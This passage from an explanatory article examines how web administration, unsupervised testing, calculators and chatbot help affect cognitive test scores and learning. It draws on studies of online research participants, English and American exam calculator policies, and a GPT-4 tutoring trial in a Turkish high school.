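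Gatz and colleagues combined web test scores with other information, including answers about how well people managed everyday activities, to estimate each person's probability of being impaired. These estimates agreed well with the classification based on telephone scores. Because the method uses several kinds of evidence, the result depends less on any one test that a person could do with a calculator.

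The Health and Retirement Study (2026) now stores web scores under separate names and provides a version of the 27-point score adjusted for how people took the tests. Its documentation describes the web advantage as small and limited to some tests. The web survey also leaves out counting backwards. Staff statistically estimate every web respondent's score on that task, so up to two of the 27 points come from a task the person never did.

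### False trends

A change in how people take a test can also hide a real decline. Suppose a group's average on serial sevens falls by 0.1 points every two years as its members age, and taking the test on the web adds 0.35 points.

| Year | How the group takes the test | Average with an interviewer every time | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Interviewer | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 2018 | Web | 4.00 | 4.35 |
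| 2020 | Interviewer | 3.90 | 3.90 |

The group appears to improve by 0.25 points and then lose 0.45 in two years, when its ability has actually declined slowly throughout. Domingue and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in the 2018 experiment. A researcher who didn't know about the switch might look for a treatment that helped in 2018 or an illness that struck afterwards.

The error could be harder to notice in the national average. If half of the people in a survey moved to the web and gained 0.35 points, the average would rise by about 0.17 even if nobody's ability had changed. If they moved gradually over several rounds of the survey, older Americans' thinking would appear to improve slowly, and fewer people would score below the cut-off for impairment.

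The comparison group in the 2018 experiment offers some protection. The study again assigned 40% of eligible households to the telephone in 2020, so researchers could measure the gap between web and telephone a second time instead of assuming it had stayed the same. This costs more than moving everyone to the web. Al Baghal advises testing everyone in the same way wherever possible.

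## Intelligence tests taken at home without a supervisor

Nobody could see whether web respondents in the Health and Retirement Study used a calculator. Psychologists have had the same problem with tests of intelligence and knowledge, and have often compared people who take a test alone with people who take it under supervision, which they call proctoring. The supervisor may sit in the room or watch by webcam.

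*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2018) combined 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. Unsupervised scores averaged 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.31.

The effect on how people rank depends on who gained. In the earlier score model, an equal gain for everybody leaves the ranking unchanged. If the average rises by 0.20 standard deviations because a fifth of people use an aid worth one standard deviation, the correlation between scores and ability falls to 0.93. If the same rise comes from a tenth of people using an aid worth two standard deviations, the correlation falls to 0.86.

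Steger and colleagues found that the size of the gap didn't depend significantly on the stakes, on whether examiners had taken measures against cheating, or on whether the test was on paper or computer. The gap was significantly smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to find online, which points towards cheating. They also suggest that people may do better at home because they are less nervous, but that would presumably help on both kinds of task. The studies appeared between 2001 and 2017, when a search engine was about the best hidden help available apart from another person.

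A later and much larger experiment found no inflation. Zinn, Landrock and Gnambs (2020), in *Web-based and mixed-mode cognitive large-scale assessments in higher education*, used a German study that had randomly assigned 17,473 students to take a science test under supervision or alone on the web. At the same level of ability, students scored slightly higher under supervision than on the web, by 0.87 of 36 points on paper and 0.48 on a computer. If many web students had looked up answers, they should have scored higher than the supervised students. But the web scores were less reliable, at about 0.70 compared with 0.80, so more of their variation was measurement error.

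### A German intelligence test with and without a webcam

Most studies of unsupervised intelligence tests have used reasoning problems, which are hard to solve with a search engine. Scherrer and colleagues included tasks that are easier to cheat on. In spring 2025 they recruited 226 adults in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 33 tasks covered reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). Everyone who finished and took the test seriously received £25.84 for about two and a half hours, whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to cheat.

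People who were willing to appear on camera were randomly assigned to take the test with a webcam recording them (74 people) or without one (75 people). Another 77, who had told Prolific that they did not agree to video recording, also took the test unsupervised. The table shows average scores for each ability, on scales where the webcam group averages about zero.

| Ability | Webcam | No webcam, by random assignment | No webcam, by own choice |
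|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Short-term memory | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Processing speed | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Divergent thinking | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Memory was the only ability on which both unsupervised groups did better, as one would expect if some people took notes. The groups did not differ significantly overall, although the effect of supervision varied significantly across abilities. On individual abilities, the only significant difference was in divergent thinking, between the webcam group and the people who had declined filming.

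Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the webcam group may have scored higher on reasoning and speed because people work harder when someone is watching, while fixed pay encourages those who aren't watched to finish quickly and do just well enough. If so, a webcam could raise scores by increasing effort and lower them by preventing cheating, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving an average difference of zero.

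The random assignment also produced rather uneven groups. In the webcam group, 46% had a university degree, compared with 21% in the group assigned to take the test without a webcam. Adjusting for education and employment did not change the overall pattern, but with only about 75 people in each group, the study had less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, the average that Steger and colleagues had found. People in the third group chose their own condition, so they may differ from the others in ways unrelated to cameras.

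Reviewers who watched the recordings saw three of the 74 people cheating. Between them, the three photographed the screen, wrote notes, used a phone to solve tasks and read answers aloud from it. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. This rate is also for people who knew a camera was on. The webcam did not record the screen, so reviewers would not have noticed a search engine or chatbot in another window.

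### Measurement invariance in one memory task

Before comparing the averages, Scherrer and colleagues checked for measurement invariance. Their statistical model estimated each person's memory from nine tasks, along with an intercept for each task, which is the predicted score for someone at a fixed level of memory. If the test works the same way with and without a webcam, the intercepts should match.

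On the second verbal memory task, the intercept was −0.29 with a webcam, 0.09 for people randomly assigned to go without one, and 0.18 for those who had declined filming. If two people had equally good memories, as judged by the tasks together, the one without a webcam would score roughly 0.4 points higher on this task. Notes are an obvious possible explanation, because words are quick to write down or photograph.

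One of the number tasks showed the same pattern, but a picture task was easier with the webcam on, and on another verbal task one unsupervised group scored above the webcam group and the other below it. Note-taking could explain the results for only two of these four tasks. To make the model fit, Scherrer and colleagues had to let 6 of the 27 intercepts vary between groups, slightly more than the 20% that researchers usually accept. They could keep all the intercepts equal for reasoning, speed and divergent thinking, so averages for these three abilities are comparable across conditions, but averages for memory may not be.

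This check can miss cheating. If notes improved people's results on all nine memory tasks in proportion to how strongly each task depends on memory, the improvement would look like better memory in the model, and the intercepts would still match. Only comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups could reveal such cheating, and the groups in this study were too small for that comparison to detect anything but a large effect. Scherrer and colleagues say the check may also miss cheating by a few individuals. They recommend supervision for memory tests and caution with mental arithmetic, but are not very concerned about reasoning tests taken at home for research.

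### Who takes the test

People applying for a job have more reason to cheat than people paid a flat fee. Norrøne and Nordmo (2025), in *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, studied 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces. (Scherrer and colleagues give the number as 487.) Each candidate took two sets of supervised tests and another set alone at home. The home test was adaptive, meaning the computer chose questions based on how well the candidate was doing.

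Home scores were no higher than supervised ones. They also agreed with supervised scores about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other, which is stronger evidence that home and supervised scores are comparable. But in the Health and Retirement Study, this agreement fell sharply when people answered on the web. Fewer than 1% of the Norwegian candidates did suspiciously well at home, while 5% reported technical trouble or interruptions, so bad internet connections may have distorted more scores than cheating did.

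The result may not apply to employers who test applicants only once. These candidates also had to sit a supervised test during selection, where a large drop in score would look odd, and this may have discouraged them from cheating at home. The tests were also mostly reasoning problems, although scores did not drop much under supervision on a word test whose answers candidates could have partly looked up.

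In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023) separated the effect of testing people online from the effect of recruiting different people. They gave a memory task to 40 students in a laboratory, 215 students from the same university online, 300 people on Prolific and 196 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. Participants saw four letters, checked four sums and then tried to recognise the letters. In the last ten rounds they had to keep saying "mamma mia" while holding the letters in mind. This prevents people from repeating the letters to themselves, so it should make them less accurate.

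After Uittenhove and colleagues removed anomalous results, all the remaining laboratory students were less accurate in the rounds where they had to say "mamma mia" while remembering letters. Accuracy did not fall for about 16% of the students tested online, 17% of the Prolific participants and 42% of those on Mechanical Turk. Uittenhove and colleagues take this as a sign that people ignored the instruction. Writing the letters down would also keep accuracy from falling, because participants could read them back while saying "mamma mia".

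Of the laboratory students, 88% passed every quality check, compared with 73% of the students online, 71% of the Prolific participants and 35% of those on Mechanical Turk. The choice of participants therefore mattered more than the place. The 15-point drop between students in the laboratory and students at home is still a concern, but its size is uncertain because only 40 people took part in the laboratory. These figures measure careful participation in general and not how many people used aids.

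### AI assistants as a hidden aid

An AI assistant can work out an answer to a new question, whereas a search engine helps only if the answer is already online. *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (2024) warns that job applicants could use an AI assistant to inflate their scores on ability tests, which employers had considered harder to fake than personality tests. Scherrer and colleagues thought that pattern puzzles would resist cheating because describing a puzzle to a helper takes time. This argument is already weak, since a test-taker can send a chatbot a screenshot.

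An often-quoted 2023 estimate is that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. The estimate is based on a single writing task of a kind chatbots do well, and later measurements vary widely.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

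*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence, because it uses records of what people asked the chatbot. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for relevant conversations that took place during a study. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or substantially contributed to an answer in 1% of them, with no detectable rise over the period. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

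The 1% figure is an average over all kinds of studies, including opinion surveys. About half of the assisted submissions, or 0.5% of all submissions, involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. If one submission in ten was a test of such abilities, the rate on those tests would be about 5%. Sehgal and colleagues also had no record of whether participants used other chatbots during the studies, though three-quarters of these people used them more than once a month. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably ask it for help more often than the average participant.

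In the earlier score model, an aid worth two standard deviations lowers the correlation between scores and ability to 0.98 if 1% of people use it, and to 0.88 if 8% do. For experiments that compare group averages, Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses shrinks an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same reduction as if the treatment had no effect on a tenth of the participants.

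AI use also seems to vary between groups. Stanford's business school describes a survey of Prolific participants in which men, Black people, Republicans, graduates and newcomers to the site were more likely to say they had used AI to help with writing. On a vocabulary test, a difference in AI use could look like a difference in ability.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spend on mathematics word problems, which they can easily give to a chatbot, with the time they spend on problems that require graphs. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised assessments but did not change in supervised ones. Hidden AI use is the most likely explanation, because a general decline in effort or a change in teaching would probably have affected both settings.

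### Ways of enforcing the ban

The easiest method is to tell people the rule. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI appeared to use it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked, though the difference could be due to chance. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, also told Prolific participants not to use outside language models, and still had to exclude 7 of 54 for using external tools. An explicit rule at least prevents participants from claiming they didn't know. But according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, a warning may also give people the idea of using AI.

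People who break the rule are seldom penalized. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 assisted submissions where the study's instructions explicitly prohibited AI. Researchers made a payment decision on 60 and paid for all of them.

Scherrer and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which reminding Chinese university students about honesty before an exam significantly reduced cheating, both with and without a supervisor. Surprisingly, there was more cheating in the supervised condition.

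The evidence for using webcams is more consistent when cheating is easy. Scherrer and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Karim, Kaminsky and Behrend, who randomly assigned 295 American adults to take tests with or without video recording. People without a camera cheated more and scored higher on a test with searchable answers. Scores did not differ on abstract pattern puzzles, where searching did not help. A camera pointed at the test-taker's face may miss a chatbot on the screen. Recording the screen would reveal more, but it costs more and intrudes more on privacy, and some people already refuse the webcam.

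The meta-analysis and the Norwegian results suggest that questions people can't look up worked well against search engines. Such questions protect much less against a chatbot that can solve new problems, so examiners should not treat studies from before 2023 as evidence that a reasoning test is safe.

The evidence that time limits reduce cheating is mostly indirect. A limit should work best when using the aid takes longer than doing the task, and Scherrer and colleagues found no sign of cheating on simple tasks that rewarded speed. The German science test had a 29-minute limit and showed no score inflation, but Zinn and colleagues had no untimed version for comparison. A limit might even reward cheating on mathematics problems that a chatbot can answer faster than a student. Time limits can also harm honest work. Welzel and Vincent removed their time limit after people in a small pilot wrote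 short, superficial answers.

Asking people afterwards whether they used AI identifies only those who are willing to admit it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI, even though copying and pasting had revealed that several of them did. On Mechanical Turk 39% admitted it, less than half the proportion that Xu and Malkin suspected. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. In another group, an indirect method that hid individual replies gave an estimate of 14%, which is not significantly different. Yet 68% of the workers whose chat histories they examined had done so at least once. Those workers were regular ChatGPT users with about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many opportunities. Some people also probably forget asking a chatbot a single question, or don't think of it as help.

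Software can record how participants enter their answers. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used a tool that analyses keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants. Such tools are best at catching pasted paragraphs and are less useful for an intelligence test, where the answer may be a single number or a click. Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

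Blocking copy and paste does not reliably prevent cheating. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Making cheating harder apparently did not get people to do the work themselves if they had never intended to.

Since a few people do most of the cheating, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers' records across many studies as well as their individual answers. Without the most frequent 5% of AI users, the rate of AI use in their data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. An employer can also give promising applicants a short supervised test later, as the Norwegian military did, and look into any large drop in scores.

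These methods assume that a person is taking the test. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes between getting help with parts of a study and handing the whole study to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself. *CogArena* (2026) measures how well agents complete online experiments designed for people, including ones with pictures and timed keypresses. So memory and reaction-time tasks may not keep agents out for long.

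Agents still seem uncommon in most online research. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of companies that supply survey participants, in which a detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company as possibly written by a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues put the figure at no more than 1% on most platforms. Prolific provided the detector and funded the study. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people.

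Other detectors have done much worse. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that existing methods identified surveys completed by AI agents little better than chance. A new method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.75 means the detector ranks a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human three times out of four. The new method might help a researcher decide which results to examine more closely, but it is far too inaccurate to justify accusing an individual of cheating.

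## School mathematics exams with calculators or AI help

Schools can enforce a ban on calculators more easily than researchers who test people at home, because a supervisor is in the room. Even so, Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026) counts 2,225 cases of cheating with phones and other smart devices in summer 2025. Schools find it harder to decide which parts of mathematics pupils should do unaided. Exam bodies in England and the United States have reached different answers, and some of their reasons concern teaching more than measurement.

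### Multiplying and knowing when to multiply

To work out 38 × 27 on paper, a pupil multiplies 38 by 7 to get 266, multiplies 38 by 20 to get 760, and adds the two to get 1,026. The pupil needs to know the times tables, carry digits and remember that the 2 in 27 stands for 20. Someone who forgets the last of these adds 76 instead of 760 and gets 342. A calculator does all of this, so a correct answer would show only that the pupil can press the right keys.

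England tests this kind of long multiplication at age 11. *Administering Paper 1* (2026), the government's Standards and Testing Agency's instructions to schools, bans calculators but requires every pupil to have a pen or pencil. A correct answer to a long multiplication question earns two marks, and a wrong answer may still earn one if the pupil shows a formal method. Paper would spoil the Wechsler Arithmetic subtest as a measure of working memory, but English schools teach written multiplication and want to measure it.

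In a word problem, however, a calculator does only the arithmetic, and the pupil still has to choose the operation. Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* gives an example from when one of the tests for 11-year-olds allowed calculators. Tickets for a school play cost £2.75 each and Dev sold 23, so how much money did he collect? The pupil has to see that this calls for multiplication, which gives £63.25. If the pupil adds the two numbers instead, the calculator will just as accurately give 25.75.

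Allowing a calculator can make a word problem a better measure of reasoning. Suppose Amira picks the right operation 90% of the time and calculates correctly 60% of the time, while Ben picks the right operation 60% of the time and calculates correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, each gets 54% of the questions right without a calculator. With a calculator that removes all the arithmetic errors, Amira gets 90% and Ben 60%. These scores are a better measure of who understands word problems. To find out who can calculate, a teacher should give both students a calculation such as 38 × 27 without a calculator.

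A person can tell a pupil which operation to use, which a calculator can't do. In an example from the Standards and Testing Agency's instructions, a pupil finding 95% of 240 asks whether to multiply, and the teacher has to decline to answer. Teachers may read words and numbers aloud to a pupil who asks, but not mathematical symbols, because naming a symbol might reveal what to do.

### England's ban for 11-year-olds

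Before 2014, English pupils took three mathematics papers at the end of primary school. One was a mental arithmetic test, one allowed calculators and one did not, according to a BBC article preserved by News Sniffer. In November 2012 Elizabeth Truss, the education and childcare minister, announced that the government would ban calculators in these tests from 2014.

The ban initially covered the main test, for pupils working at what were then levels 3 to 5. A separate test for the strongest pupils still had a calculator paper in 2014, according to the title of the Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2, level 6, 2014 mathematics tests* (2014). This exception ended in 2016, when a new test replaced both. The *Key stage 2 mathematics test framework* gives 40 marks to an arithmetic paper and 70 to two papers on fluency, problem-solving and reasoning, and does not permit calculators in any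 of them.

The need to measure arithmetic properly would justify banning calculators in the first paper, though it is a weaker reason for banning them in the other two, which carry nearly two-thirds of the marks. But Truss (2012) mainly wanted to change lessons. She argued that children should be confident with addition, subtraction, times tables and division before they used a calculator for harder sums, and that banning it from the test would make them less dependent on it in class. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* reports that the government review behind the decision had concluded that calculators should not make up for poor written and mental arithmetic.

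The government cited a 2007 international survey as evidence that calculators were overused. According to WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), 98% of ten-year-olds in England were allowed to use calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46%. These figures include every child who was allowed to use a calculator, whether they used it every day or once a month.

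Teaching unions objected that pupils need to be fluent with calculators, and BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* quotes one union leader calling the ban "a retrograde step". In comments republished in University of Oxford's *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*, Terezinha Nunes, a professor of educational studies, argued that a test without calculators must either neglect reasoning or demand less of it, because pupils spend time calculating. This is the problem in the example of Amira and Ben, and test designers can reduce it by using easy numbers in reasoning questions. If tickets cost £3 and Dev sold 20, most 11-year-olds who choose multiplication will get the answer. But such questions can't use realistic prices or messy data, and some children will still lose marks to slips.

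A ban might make the reasoning papers slightly less accurate but still improve children's arithmetic by changing how teachers use the year before the test. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much children learn, which nobody can find out by examining the test alone.

### Separate papers at 16

English pupils take another mathematics exam at about 16, for a qualification called the GCSE. Ofqual's *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2014) requires exam boards to reserve between 33% and 50% of the marks for questions that pupils must answer without a calculator. The previous range was 25% to 50%. The 2017 version of the document contains the same rule.

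The exam board AQA meets the rule on the minimum non-calculator share with three papers of equal weight. AQA's *Specification at a glance* (2014) lists Paper 1 as the non-calculator paper, with 80 marks and exactly a third of the total, which is about the lowest share the rule permits. AQA's *General administration* says pupils must have a calculator for Papers 2 and 3, so no pupil should take those papers unaided.

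Any part of the GCSE course can appear in Paper 1, the non-calculator paper. A pupil might add fractions by hand in that paper and use a calculator for a long percentages problem in another. The required content includes formal written methods for whole numbers, decimals and fractions. Pupils must also be able to check answers by estimation, including answers obtained using technology. For example, a pupil finding the cost of 23 school play tickets at £2.75 each might type 23 × 275 and get 6,325. A rough estimate of £60 should reveal the missing decimal point.

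The 2014 rules also banned calculators that could manipulate algebraic symbols, differentiate or integrate symbolically, or communicate with other machines. Calculators couldn't have stored formulas, or formulas printed on their lids. Ofqual's *Regulating Use of Calculators in New GCSEs, AS and A Levels* (2015) explains that if a calculator can carry out complex tasks, the exam tests how well the student uses it instead of testing the student's mathematics.

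Ofqual nevertheless decided to drop its own detailed list of calculator restrictions. It thought the list would need constant updating as technology changed, and that the same worries applied in subjects such as physics. It also did not want to rule on particular calculator models. Under Ofqual's *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs* (2016), exam boards must make sure that exams with calculators remain fit for purpose and must publish any restrictions. Little changed for pupils, because the boards already shared a policy almost identical to Ofqual's list, but the boards became responsible for working out which functions would undermine each exam.

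According to Ofqual's *Response to Department for Education steer letter*, GCSE exams used to test whether pupils could remember certain formulas as well as use them. Since 2022 exam boards have had to provide the formulas. A pupil given the quadratic formula still has to recognise when it applies, put the right numbers into it and do the working, but no longer has to remember it.

Before 2022, such a sheet would have replaced part of what the exam measured. It no longer does, because the Department for Education has removed recall of these formulas from the required content. Ofqual (2026) confirmed in May that the sheets will stay for the remaining life of the current GCSEs. Kenney explains in *Exam aids for maths and science GCSE exams to continue* that they began as a response to learning lost in the pandemic, but many respondents to the consultation defended them on the grounds that nobody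 needs to memorise formulas they could look up in real life. While the original reason was fairness to pupils whose schooling had been disrupted, this newer one is about which abilities are worth measuring, so it would apply just as well to pupils who had no disruption.

The rules may change again when new GCSEs arrive. On 30 November 2026 the Department for Education opened a consultation, *Education for all* (2026), on a new national curriculum and the first set of new GCSE content.

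### American exams

The National Assessment of Educational Progress measures what American pupils know and reports results for groups such as states instead of giving each child a grade. NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs it, bans calculators in some sections of the mathematics assessment. In past assessments, the ban covered about two-thirds of the sections.

Separate sections help the national assessment in much the same way as separate papers help the GCSE. They can also keep results comparable over time, provided the rules stay the same. If the agency allowed calculators in every section, scores might rise without any improvement in teaching, just as scores rose when the Health and Retirement Study moved its tests to the web. NAGB's *NAEP Math Assessment Framework* was updated for 2026 onwards, so anyone comparing results from before and after the change needs to check that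 the test conditions still match.

The SAT, an exam that many American universities use in admissions, has moved towards allowing calculators. Its older version had a 25-minute mathematics section without them, and College Board's *Spring 2022 Digital SAT School Day Accommodated Testing Manual* (2022) provides the script that supervisors read out for it. Even in that section, some students with special approval could use a basic four-function calculator. The College Board, which runs the exam, presumably thought that the section did not mainly measure basic arithmetic, since the calculator would otherwise have replaced the ability being tested.

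The current SAT allows calculators throughout its math section. American students have taken this version since March 2024, according to *How to Conquer the SAT Math Section*, a guide by the test-preparation company Academic Approach. The College Board explained that allowing calculators throughout better reflects how people use mathematical tools in school and in life. Its *SAT Suite of Assessments Calculator Policy* lets students use the Desmos graphing calculator built into the testing software or bring an approved one of their own. It forbids calculators with computer algebra, which can rearrange and solve equations symbolically.

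Building a calculator into the exam provides one to students who can't afford their own. Students still differ in how well they use it, and test-preparation companies now teach Desmos techniques. The difference between permitted and forbidden tools is also rather small. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by hand, a student can factorise it into (x − 2)(x − 3) and get the answers 2 and 3. With a graphing calculator, the student can plot the expression and see where the curve crosses the horizontal axis. A computer algebra system would give the same two numbers. Banning computer algebra therefore makes very little difference on this question, although it matters more on questions that ask for a general formula with letters in it.

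An admissions officer can no longer tell from an SAT score how well an applicant does algebra by hand. This may not matter for a history degree, but a physics department that expects students to follow long derivations on a blackboard might want that information and would have to get it some other way.

### Evidence on scores and learning

In *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*, Stacey (2014) of England's National Foundation for Educational Research tested how much a calculator ban changes scores. The study compared two large groups of pupils aged nine and ten on the same 30-question test. One group had taken it with a calculator about two years before the other took it without one. The groups were of similar ability, but the pupils were not randomly assigned.

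The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average and did significantly worse on only two questions. Stacey concluded that most children did not depend on calculators and that removing the calculator paper from the national tests might be a mistake.

The same result could support the ban. The government had announced the ban between the two rounds of testing, so the second group may have had more practice in written arithmetic. If that practice made up for the missing calculators, the policy was working as Truss intended. Stacey's comparison also can't show whether calculators changed how children ranked, because different children took the two versions. In the American survey of ageing, the change in how people ranked was more damaging than the change in the average.

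*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies. In most school years, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved their pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade (about age nine or ten), however, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. This gives some support to Truss's claim that children can start using calculators too early, although one unusual year among many may be due to chance.

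*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies that compared students taught with and without calculators. When students used calculators in both lessons and tests, their operational and problem-solving skills appeared to improve. When they took the test without a calculator, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills.

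Only the unaided tests show clearly what the students had learned. If a class uses calculators all year and on the final test, a higher score may mean that the students understand more mathematics, or only that the calculator is doing their arithmetic. Ellington's more modest result from the unaided tests is therefore more useful for judging whether calculators harm learning. It suggests that they usually don't, at least as teachers used them in those studies.

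A later review for the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that funds research on teaching, was more positive. Richardson reports in *Calculators 'a plus' for young mathematicians after all* that the review found calculators can help with arithmetic, and with problem-solving when teachers use them properly, and that they are most useful as part of planned teaching. None of this shows what happens if pupils use a calculator for every sum, the habit that worried Truss.

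### Testing the person together with the tool

Some philosophers and educational researchers would question whether exams should take away tools at all. Adults normally work with notes, software and reference books, so an exam without them measures how people perform in conditions they seldom face elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it without help. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for Inga. They think it makes no difference that the information is outside his skull. On their view, a memory test that took away the notebook would measure Otto with part of his memory missing.

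"The Extended Mind" doesn't treat every handy object as part of the mind. In its example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. An engineer's own calculator might meet these conditions, but one that a supervisor hands out at the start of an exam probably wouldn't. An AI assistant is a harder case. People can consult one on their phones all day, but they shouldn't trust every answer automatically. If they check its answers as they would a colleague's, it is less like Otto's notebook.

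Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, makes a similar case about education without relying on a theory of where the mind ends. He contrasts the "person-solo", who works from memory alone, with the "person-plus", who also uses notebooks, tools and other people. A student's notebook contains some of the thinking the student did during the course, so Perkins wants teachers to care about what the student can do with it. Applied to exams, this suggests that a school preparing future accountants should test them with a spreadsheet open, because someone who is very good at long division but can't use a spreadsheet would make a poor accountant.

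This argument is right for many purposes, and the GCSE already reflects part of it by allowing calculators in some papers. It works less well when an examiner needs to know what the person contributes. A doctor assessing Otto for Alzheimer's disease wants to learn about his brain, and the notebook would hide the problem that brought him to the clinic. The doctor can agree with Clark and Chalmers that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still want to test his brain without it.

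An unaided test also shows what a person can do when the tool is missing or gives a wrong answer. Most adults carry a phone, so a missing tool is a modest concern. Wrong answers are more common, because people press the wrong keys, choose the wrong operation or get bad advice from an AI assistant.

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of exam questions correctly. A student who copies every answer scores 90%, one who corrects half of the assistant's mistakes scores 95%, and one who corrects all of them scores 100%. Students whose unaided scores could range from 0% to 100% end up within ten points of each other. If the assistant is right only half the time, the scores range from 50% to 100% and depend much more on the student. As assistants improve, aided exams may therefore measure students' own ability less well, even though the student and the assistant together do better work.

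A teacher could also measure the ability to catch mistakes by giving students a page of worked solutions, some of them wrong, and asking them to find the errors. That would be closer to what many people do with AI at work than solving every problem from scratch. An unaided exam tests this ability less directly, because someone who can solve a problem alone may still miss a mistake in a confident, well-written answer.

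### Practising with GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes the effects *with* a technology, which people get while using it, from the effects *of* the technology, which remain after they put it away. Supporters of person-plus testing are mostly interested in the first kind. Schools also care about the second, because pupils are supposed to leave with new abilities.

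Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured performance with and without AI help in a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without any aids.

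The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was much like the ChatGPT of the time. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. Teachers supplied it with correct solutions and advice on common mistakes, and the researchers told it to give hints without revealing the full answer.

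The table sets the control group's average at 100 in each column, so the other figures are relative to it and are not percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Group | Practice, with any permitted help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice and then 17% worse in the exam. Anyone judging by practice work alone would have ranked them above the control group, even though they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, but their exam scores were not significantly different from the control group's.

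Many students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. GPT-4 was wrong about half the time on these problems, usually because it used the wrong method and sometimes because it made an arithmetic error. A student who copied from it could learn a wrong method and miss the chance to practise the right one. GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions, so it avoided most of these mistakes, which probably explains much of its larger gain in practice scores.

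More recent models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics. This should prevent students from learning wrong methods, but it might make copying even more tempting. In Grinschgl and colleagues' picture-copying task, which involved no wrong answers, students who could easily look back still remembered less, so even a perfectly accurate aid can impair memory.

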